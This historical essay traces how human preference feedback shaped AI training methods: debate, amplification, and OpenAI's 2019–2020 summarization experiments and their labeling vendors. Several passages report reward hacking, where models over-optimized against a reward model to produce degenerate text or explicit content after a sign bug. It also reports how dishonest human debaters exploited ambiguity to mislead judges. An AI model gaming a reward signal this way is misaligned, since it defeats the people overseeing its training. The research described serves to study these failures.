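Older research on learning from preferences dealt mostly with robots and control problems. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) also lists a 2012 method by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues that learned a model of people's preferences.

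Labeling vendors played no part in this earlier research. Wilson's team used a statistical model instead of people to generate all the preferences in its experiments. Akrour's team asked for comparisons of an agent's whole runs, on problems simple enough for the researchers to choose by hand which features of the behavior should count. The 2017 experiments replaced the whole runs with short clips and the hand-chosen features with neural networks. They used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments but less than ten times as much human time.

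Short clips made the work look much more like a microtask, but there was too little of it for the labeling industry to have had much influence. One person could do all the comparisons for an Atari game in an afternoon.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

A person can see whether a robot has landed a backflip but may not be able to tell whether a thousand-page proof is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to judge answers that are too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same one, argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

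"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking two systems where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska system has no good answer, Bali wins. The debate leaves out beaches, prices and the weather in Alaska. But if both systems are good at debating, each will use the argument most likely to win, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out. This reasoning depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

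Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how a judge could check far more than the judge could work out alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, must state how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 30 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

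To put this more generally, let $H$ be a fast algorithm that takes the place of the judge. If it only checks one answer $x$ to a question $q$, it can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x \; H(q, x)$$

which means that there is an answer the judge would accept. If an opponent can reply with $y$, this becomes

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y)$$

so now the answer has to survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters could answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks answers is limited to the class NP, which is probably much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and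 people are not algorithms.

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a small neural network instead of human judges. The network had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had chosen in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. In informal games, people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won.

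In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed another method, iterated amplification. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones. Copies of the current AI system answer these, and the person combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful the next time. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers.

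Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for these puzzles, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers say the tests don't show whether people could do the same with real tasks.

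*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested a third approach, recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable AI system. For example, if an AI system writes a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take far too long, so one assistant summarizes the plot, another checks the grammar, and another follows how the characters develop. People train each assistant through its own reward model. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate, or whether anyone could afford enough feedback.

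All three methods were meant to turn judgments that nobody could make into ones that people could make, and their inventors did not assume that all of these people would be specialists. Leike and colleagues thought that most educated people could do the assistants' work on the novel. The judge in a debate could know very little about the subject but had to reason carefully. Irving and colleagues worried that people might stick to what they already believed, or lose track of an argument with unfamiliar terms. Their suggestions included taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. Crowdsourcing researchers already used all of these on much simpler questions.

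### People standing in for the AI

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed using human debaters to test how well people judge debates. Two experts would argue before someone who knew little about their field, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. If the expert defending the wrong answer could regularly win, training an AI system in the same way would be dangerous.

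Irving and Askell thought that machine learning researchers lacked the background to run such experiments and asked psychologists, economists and other social scientists to help. They wanted to know how well a randomly chosen person would judge, and whether people would judge better with practice or in teams. They compared this to forecasting, where a few amateurs, known as superforecasters, had predicted world events better than many professionals, and suggested that there might also be "superjudges". In *AI safety needs social scientists*, an announcement on OpenAI's website, they said that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

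They expected experts to be hard or expensive to find, but noted that machine learning was well funded and could pay for them. They were less sure that experts would know how to lie well, because scientists have usually practiced only telling the truth, while an AI debater would learn any trick that helped it win.

A few informal debates about theoretical computer science showed how much the format mattered. In one, the lay judge who was present throughout chose the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions.

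Later in 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate much more systematically. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on physics puzzles that are easy to understand but hard to get right. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most 10 minutes.

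At first the debaters wrote messages of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the finished debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk. It gave up this plan partly because workers there, even those screened for ability, tried to finish as quickly as possible. This is evidence that the most easily available workers did not suit debate. The team then found better judges, who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour".

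Dishonest debaters often won by avoiding questions. They pretended not to understand, asked questions of their own, or repeated the most persuasive part of their argument. The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to pick one disputed claim and argue only about that, then pick a smaller claim within it, and so on until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

Under the new rules, liars took advantage of ambiguous words instead. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The iceberg displaces more water only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but greater displacement would make the tub overflow only if it means the ice and the air together. The liar could switch meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had too little space to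 explain the trick.

To prevent this, the team let debaters cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, which had not seen the later arguments. The liar then had to choose a meaning before knowing which step the opponent would attack. An AI system can answer from a saved copy of itself, but people can't, so the team had to invent substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point. Cross-examination seemed promising, but a liar could still present an argument so large that the honest debater could not find the mistake, even though they knew there was one. Under the rules, an argument stood if nobody could point to a flaw in it.

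Amplification also depended on whether questions could be split into parts and the answers put back together, which only people could test. According to Irving and Askell, teams of people did this in Factored Cognition, a project at the research organization Ought. In 2021 Wu and colleagues, citing Ought's research, still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split this way.

### Books in small pieces

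Wu and colleagues avoided the question in their book project by choosing a task that software could split. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (words or parts of words). The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries, first in groups of 10 to 13. At each stage, labelers compared summaries only with the text the model had been given, which after the first stage consisted of earlier summaries.

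Two of the researchers, Christiano and Long Ouyang, had also worked on the debate experiments. When they worked with books, they no longer needed expert debaters or people who could work out how to divide a problem. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 of these small judgments and demonstrations, labelers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

The model could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so it would have had to read the books in pieces however skilled the labelers were and however much time they had. The labelers were also not anonymous pieceworkers, although the small pieces resemble microtasks. OpenAI trained them, paid them by the hour and talked with them on Slack, and a second labeler often gave detailed comments on their work.

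The researchers considered letting labelers look at the original text when a summary was confusing or contradicted itself. They liked the idea but decided against it, mainly because the models could not take in enough text and the software would have become more complicated. They also mention that it would have made the labelers' task somewhat harder, so labor had some influence on the decision, though probably not the most.

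To test the finished system, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best version of the largest model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on more than 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labelers' own.

Many of the mistakes came from splitting the books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. The model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A small clue in a mystery novel may also seem too unimportant to summarize until the last chapter explains it. Mistakes accumulated from one level to the next, as Leike and colleagues had feared, and labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. More expert labelers could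 have summarized the passages better, but they still could not have judged from a passage alone what would matter much later in the book.

### Why quick comparisons got ahead

By 2021 OpenAI had used comparisons to train models on video games and novels, while experiments on debate still used human debaters. The simplest explanation is that language models were not good enough to debate. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that dialogue systems were far from human performance, and a year later Irving and Askell called debates in natural language "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". Comparisons were useful much earlier because a person can choose the better of two clumsy attempts at a backflip, but a judge would learn nothing from a debate between two incoherent systems.

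A shortage of suitable people could still have slowed the research. The 2019 experiments needed debaters who understood physics and could lie convincingly about it, which labeling vendors did not normally test for. Barnes and colleagues thank four contractors by name and did much of the testing within their own team. With many such people available, they could have tried more versions of the rules.

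In the physics debates, OpenAI used capable judges and gave them an hour, but the dishonest debaters still won too often. The team had found faults in the method that better judges did not fix. This is evidence against the strongest form of the labor hypothesis, which holds that more skilled people would have changed the methods and not just the pace of the work.

The cost of judging does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. If a debate takes 10 minutes to judge, 5,500 judgments would take about 917 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the same number of Atari clips. At $50 an hour, the judging would cost about $46,000, and using AI systems as debaters would add almost nothing. That is much more than the $36 for the Atari clips, but a well-funded laboratory could have paid it for a method that worked. Irving and colleagues also planned to train a model to predict the judges'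 decisions, so people would need to judge only some of the debates.

Later experiments with human judges were more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions and could quote from a text the judge was not allowed to read in full. Earlier studies of such questions had limited debates to one or two turns, but here the judge could join the discussion. Judges gave probabilities instead of naming a winner, so they could indicate that a debate had not helped them. The researchers found that judges could use the debates to work out the truth.

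Quotations may have made the judges' task easier than in the physics debates, because a judge can trust the words of a quotation without knowing the rest of the text. The 2023 experiment therefore suggests that people can be good enough judges when the format gives them evidence they can check, but it doesn't prove that debate would now work on the ice cube problem.

Debate has remained a research topic since then. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work at Anthropic on a research agenda developed there and at New York University. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) presented the basic problem as still unsolved: people find it hard to give useful feedback on a long policy or scientific report if they don't understand the science.

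Researchers have also returned to the problem of arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw in them. They have designed a debate protocol that they believe avoids this problem, as long as small changes in the debaters' starting probabilities don't change the result much. To argue that a system trained this way is safe, they must still assume that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions they judge.

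## OpenAI's summarization experiments and their labeling vendors, 2019–2020

In 2019, while a team at OpenAI was testing debates about physics puzzles, Christiano also worked on a project that trained language models on comparisons. The project's paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), presents the work partly as preparation for debate and amplification, because both need AI systems that can communicate in natural language.

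The comparisons came from Scale AI. According to Bloomberg News' *Silicon Valley's latest unicorn is run by a 22-year-old* (2019), Scale had about 30,000 contract workers in summer 2019, who labeled images for self-driving car companies such as Waymo and Cruise. OpenAI was one of its newer customers and used the service to label text. The researchers described in some detail what went wrong with this arrangement, and a year later they replaced most of it. The two projects are therefore the most direct evidence of how labor affected the methods.

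### Four texts in, one number out

The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel in a happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it had to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often add their own short summary to a long post and mark it "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read".

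OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale sent back the number of the one the labeler had picked as best. The written instructions were only a few lines long. For Reddit posts, they described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 examples that they had labeled themselves.

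Ziegler and colleagues asked about four texts at once because a labeler then had to read the post only once to judge all of them. The 2017 method had compared two clips at a time, so the researchers extended its formula. If the reward model gives the four texts scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted probability that the labeler picks text $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

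and training minimizes $-\log P(b)$. Four equal scores give each text a 25% chance. If one text is a point ahead of three equal ones, its chance rises to 48%. One pick shows that the chosen text beat three others, but not how those three compare with each other. As with InstructGPT's later rankings, saving labelers' reading time changed the loss function.

The style tasks needed only 5,000 of these choices, and models trained on 20,000 were no better. Labelers preferred the trained model's happy passages to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86%. For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 choices per task.

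Scale ran the quality checks. It first trained a few trusted labelers on the task and had them answer a large number of questions. Questions on which several of them agreed became benchmark questions, which Scale hid among the real ones, much like the gold questions used in image labeling. Its software used each freelancer's answers to these to estimate their reliability, adjust how many more benchmark questions they received, and filter out people who did badly. Sometimes Scale also checked answers against a small number of the researchers' own.

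The answers to the benchmark items mostly came from agreement among labelers, so a bad habit that the trusted labelers shared could become part of the test. The items also contained only text by the original GPT-2, so as training changed the way the model wrote, freelancers could in principle start to tell them apart from the real questions.

Checking also required human work that is not counted in the totals of 5,000 and 60,000. Ziegler and colleagues write that finding good workers for a short training run could easily take more labels than training the model.

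### The penalty for drifting from the original model

A model trained only to get high scores from a reward model will get them in strange ways. In one test, the researchers replaced the human labelers with software that recognized positive reviews, and trained GPT-2 to maximize the software's score without other constraints. GPT-2 produced strings of cheerful words, such as "Love this ride instantly", that were unrelated to the story.

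To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. Let $\rho(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model writes text $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model in training does. The full reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a certain summary 1,000 times more likely than it was at first. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value for news articles, the penalty is 0.69. The researchers had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1. This summary therefore has to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher to make up for the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the texts the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure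 of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers call this the KL penalty.

The penalty keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. On the style tasks, labelers judged only whether a passage was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. This simplified the question for labelers, but the penalty wasn't invented for that purpose. The researchers took it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train models on music and dialogue.

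The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), showed the effect of weakening the penalty. The researchers trained several models with different values of $\beta$, and labelers compared their summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more, they got worse even though the reward model predicted that they were improving, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of what people preferred. In an example from OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a man asks whether 28 is too old to take up gymnastics, and the over-trained model's summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". More careful labelers probably wouldn't have solved this problem, because a reward model can learn only from the limited range of summaries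 that people have compared.

In the 2019 project, a programming error once reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same error reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural sentences while it was trained to get the lowest possible score. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, and soon the model wrote nothing else, even when it started from an innocent passage. The labelers' responses were numbers from 0 to 3, which could not convey a warning, and the researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a training run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

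### Why OpenAI stopped asking for ratings

In an earlier version of the 2019 project, labelers rated each text from 1 to 10. At best, a rating gives more information than a choice, but the researchers ran into several problems:

- Labelers used the scale differently. Two good ones might put the texts in roughly the same order but give them quite different numbers, so the researchers had to convert everyone's ratings to a common scale.
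- The ratings drifted. As the model changed during training, labelers got used to its new level, and a 7 no longer meant what it had meant at the start.
- Simple tricks could get past the quality filter. When most texts deserved a 7 or an 8, a labeler could give those scores without reading and still look accurate.
- All this made it difficult to tell how well a labeler was doing.

Choosing among four texts avoids most of these problems. Labelers have no scale to use differently, and if the order is random, a labeler who always picks the first text will be right only about a quarter of the time.

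Ziegler and colleagues also had another reason to prefer comparisons to ratings, one less to do with managing workers. People found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give a number. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were "almost as useful" as numbers, so the researchers expected to lose little by giving up ratings.

Only the third problem, workers cheating the filter, depends mainly on the kind of labor. It matters most when a customer doesn't know the workers and can judge them only by their answers. Professors would also differ in how they use a rating scale, and the drift came from collecting ratings while the model was changing. The dropped ratings are good evidence that quality checks influenced the question format, but they were one of several reasons for it.

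Ratings had worked at least as well as comparisons in an earlier study of machine translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had university students who knew German and English judge 800 machine translations. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better of two or said they had no preference. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

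| | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After converting each student's ratings to a common scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| After also removing students who often contradicted themselves | 0.51 (8 students left) | 0.39 (5 students left) |

The students found choosing slightly easier, and on average they were more consistent with themselves when choosing, though with so few people this difference may be due to chance. Choices were hardest when both translations had mistakes and were about equally bad. A rater can give both a 2, but someone choosing must decide which mistake matters more. Reward models learned better from the converted ratings than from the choices.

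Unlike OpenAI's labelers, the students all judged translations from a fixed set, so their standards had no reason to drift. They also used a 5-point scale, which requires less precision than a 10-point one. The experiment still shows that researchers can correct for differences in how raters use a scale, as long as they can work out which raters to trust.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), two of the same researchers criticized OpenAI's papers for promoting comparisons without evaluating their reliability. This is a little unfair, because both summarization papers report how often labelers agreed. But neither reports agreement for ratings, so there is no way to check how much less reliable the 1–10 ratings were.

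### Labelers preferred copied sentences

The 2019 summarization models learned to copy. After training on 60,000 choices, they took 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source text. The Reddit model often started a summary with the first three words of the post, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

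Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

The model learned to copy partly because copied sentences are usually true. OpenAI's researchers themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote more original sentences but was accurate in just 8 and 19 cases, because it mixed up names and events. OpenAI instructed labelers to reject inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying in the instructions.

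Labelers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at giving the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain this preference. OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), attributes it to a shortcut. Labelers wanted to work fast, and checking that a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is fair, so they could pick whichever summary copied from the article.

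The agreement rates could help to test this explanation, but the paper gives two versions of them. According to its appendix, two people picked the same text out of four this often:

| | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The appendix gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between pairs of labelers, but the main text gives them as the rates between researchers and labelers. If the appendix is right, labelers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. For happy continuations, where copying didn't help, they agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. If the main text is right, this pattern may not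 exist. The researchers' figures also have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the support for the shortcut is weak even if the appendix is right.

The 2020 project provides a better test, because its labelers had no financial reason to hurry. They too preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the summary. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised and looked at 143 of these judgments, concentrating on the 20 where the copied sentences had won by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The copied sentences were 50% longer, but the researchers estimated that they would still score slightly higher after adjusting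 for length. They concluded that the labelers were generally right.

For news, the 2019 labelers may have had good reasons for the preference for copying that the researchers attributed to haste. For Reddit posts, the shortcut remains a good explanation, since the 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly there. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 team had also removed many of the worst human-written Reddit summaries, including very short ones. If the 2019 labelers did take the shortcut, the model learned to copy because of a habit that suited fast, lightly supervised labeling.

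### From continuous collection to batches

The main 2019 summarization models used online collection, in which labelers judged new summaries while the model was still training. After the first round, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Their software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting at Scale and paused training if too few answers had come back. An answer typically took about 30 minutes to arrive.

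They did this because a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's summaries might misjudge the quite different ones the model wrote later. Online collection seemed to help. When both models were trained with the same number of labels, labelers preferred the one trained with online collection to the one trained only on early summaries for 64% of the Reddit posts and 65% of the news articles. Repeating such runs with human labelers was expensive, so some of this difference may be chance. On the style tasks, the timing made no difference.

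Two of the three problems with online collection came from the software rather than from Scale. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the language model all ran together in one complicated system, so an error in any part could stop everything. It was also hard to work on one part at a time, and the researchers often had to switch to separate runs to find an error, then switch back.

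The third problem was quality control at the vendor. Scale had to change its usual quality systems a great deal because the questions were subjective and OpenAI wanted the answers so quickly. Even then, label quality sometimes fell, and often nobody noticed until the training run was over. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on that person's answers.

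Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to use batched collection. They would collect a large set of choices, train the reward model on it, keep that model fixed while training the language model, and then collect the next set. This would give Scale more time to check the answers and let the researchers work on each part separately. They also cited a 2016 study of dialogue in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulations.

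The software problems would have been a good reason to change even with perfect labelers. But the researchers believed that data quality was what limited their results and that online collection had made it worse, so Scale's difficulties probably mattered too. OpenAI also influenced Scale, which rebuilt its quality checks to provide online collection because the researchers at first thought it was essential. OpenAI's team used the fast service even for experiments that didn't need it.

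The researchers also had doubts about comparisons. When all four summaries have faults, a labeler must decide, for example, whether a small mistake is worse than a missing detail. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both are real.

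The researchers expected this to make quality control easier. Their expectation counts against the labor hypothesis, which assumes that a click is easier to check than a written answer. For subjective questions, the written answer may be easier to check, because a manager can read a criticism and judge whether it is fair, while a rating of 2 that differs from everyone else's could reflect carelessness or a different opinion.

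### Hiring and training labelers directly

The 2020 team kept Reddit as its main source of texts and used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Its two main changes to how it collected comparisons were moving completely to batches and taking over much of the management of the labelers.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of four texts is best? | Which of two summaries is better, and how sure are you? |
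| Where labelers worked | In Scale's system | On a website OpenAI built |
| How labelers were tested | Hidden items on which trusted labelers agreed | Agreement with the researchers |
| Timing | Mostly while the model trained | In large batches |

About 80 contractors worked on the project. OpenAI found them through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour, not per summary. Scale still supplied some of the labelers, but the researchers now dealt with them directly. OpenAI said it hired contractors instead of using crowdsourcing sites so that it could keep a "hands-on relationship with labelers".

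OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed their disagreements with them and wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training, during which the website sometimes told them right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. After that, they could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and some had video calls with the researchers about difficult cases. The team fired the labelers who did worst.

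On the website, labelers also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the Reddit post. This helped them notice vague summaries, which can seem clear to someone who already knows the story. Collecting the training data, about 65,000 comparisons, took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison.

The labelers were well educated but not necessarily specialists in writing. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 57% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 23% a master's degree and 5% a doctorate. Nearly half of the respondents were American and 30% were Filipino.

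On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. These figures look much better than those from 2019, but it is easier to agree by chance on one of two summaries than on one of four. To correct for this, subtract the chance rate $c$ from the agreement rate $p$ and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance:

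$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

For Reddit summaries in 2019, this gives 0.17 between researchers and labelers (0.28 using the figure from the main text) and 0.48 among researchers. In 2020 it gives 0.54 between researchers and labelers and 0.46 among researchers. The summaries came from different models, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. Still, agreement among researchers was about the same in both years, while agreement between labelers and researchers rose to at least that level.

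The 77% figure comes from comparisons of summaries by a single model, the one for which the researchers had labeled the most examples. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the training data as a whole. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many disagreements came from things one person had overlooked. Panels of labelers who discussed each comparison might therefore have produced much more consistent data, at several times the cost.

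### One label for each comparison

In image labeling, several people usually answered the same question and the majority's answer was used. OpenAI's 2020 team tried this on some of its data. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the labelers had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have agreed with the researchers about 81% of the time. The gain was probably smaller because most people misjudged some comparisons, and because the researchers' own choices were not very consistent.

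The team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible. Three labels on one pair of summaries would have cost as much as one label on each of three pairs. The team found that doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. At that rate, tripling the number would add about 1.7 points. The team didn't report how much cleaner labels would have helped, so it isn't clear that it made the better choice.

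The team also tried throwing out the less reliable data. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but the reward model still did better with them included. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The team had already trained its labelers and fired the worst, which apparently left little for the usual filters to remove. OpenAI had moved away from two standard crowdsourcing practices, repeated votes and strict filtering, to get more out of its labelers' time.

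### A result and a missing comparison

The project's best-known result is that a model trained on comparisons beat one ten times its size that had learned only by imitating Reddit users' summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by Reddit users 61% of the time, and the larger model's 43% of the time.

Some of the improvement came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. When the researchers corrected for this, the success rate of their 6.7-billion-parameter model dropped from about 70% to 65%. The reward model added to this bias. The researchers had people edit some summaries to improve them. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

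The larger problem is that the two models being compared learned from different people as well as by different methods. One learned from contractors OpenAI had trained for the purpose, and the other from Reddit users who had added a quick summary to their posts. For a fair test, the contractors would have had to spend the same amount of time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues say this was "prohibitively expensive", so their result doesn't separate the effect of using comparisons from the effect of having better labelers.

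The book project partly filled this gap, because Wu and colleagues collected both demonstrations and comparisons from trained labelers. Their results support OpenAI's choice to use comparisons, but came a year after OpenAI made that choice.

### Better labelers, the same question

The 2020 project was a good opportunity for OpenAI to drop comparisons, if it had adopted them to suit anonymous workers. It now knew its labelers, paid them by the hour and had its own website, on which it could ask them anything. Labelers also rated their confidence in each choice on a 9-point scale, and to evaluate the finished models they scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. To account for people using the confidence scale differently, the researchers worked out how confident each labeler had to be for about 80% of that person's choices to match the researchers'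 own.

The reward model learned only from which summary a labeler had preferred. The researchers supported this decision with a 2019 study of how to evaluate dialogue systems. The team still trained on comparisons even though the conditions that had made ratings hard to use were mostly gone. This is strong evidence that the available labor was not the only thing that kept OpenAI from using a different method.

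Habit is another possible explanation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) argues that later research on RLHF mostly refined the design choices that first made it popular and seldom questioned them. If so, a choice that suited the workers of 2019 could have survived after the workers changed. But OpenAI had already used comparisons in its 2017 experiments, so the habit did not start with Scale.

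There is better evidence that labor influenced the details. OpenAI moved to batches partly because of problems with fast quality control, and dropped the 1–10 ratings partly because a filter was easy to cheat. The way people worked also affected what the models learned, most clearly if the 2019 labelers rewarded copying because they were rushing. In each case, though, OpenAI could change the arrangement within about a year, which a researcher stuck with unsuitable computer chips could not have done. The change took a purpose-built website and a lot of the researchers' own time, and a smaller laboratory might have had to accept whatever a vendor offered.

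In 2019, the researchers had suggested using written criticisms and corrections, but in 2020 this was still an idea for the future. A lack of suitable people can't have been the main obstacle by then. Labelers could already explain their decisions on the website, and the researchers read these explanations when the preference for copied news sentences surprised them, but they never used the explanations to train the reward model.

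## Instruction tuning built from existing crowdsourced datasets, 2020–2023

Researchers outside OpenAI began to train models on the directions that labeling projects had written for their workers. By 2020 researchers had paid crowdworkers to produce many language datasets, and each set of directions had to make sense to a stranger. A model could in principle use the same directions. Since the workers' answers already existed, researchers could train a model on the directions and answers together without paying for new labels. This became one form of instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each stated as an instruction, so that it can follow new instructions.

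### GPT-2 tries three crowdworking jobs

Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, gave the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 three jobs that crowdworkers had already done. To make the dataset SNLI, workers had read a photo's caption and written one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD, they had written questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and for NewsQA, they had written questions about the highlights of a news story.

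Efrat and Levy had to adapt the crowdworkers' original instructions for GPT-2. SQuAD's workers had typed into a box marked "Ask a question here" and clicked a button to select the answer. GPT-2 could take only text as input, so they ended its instructions with a line asking for the questions. Without such lines, GPT-2 got nothing right on any of the three tasks.

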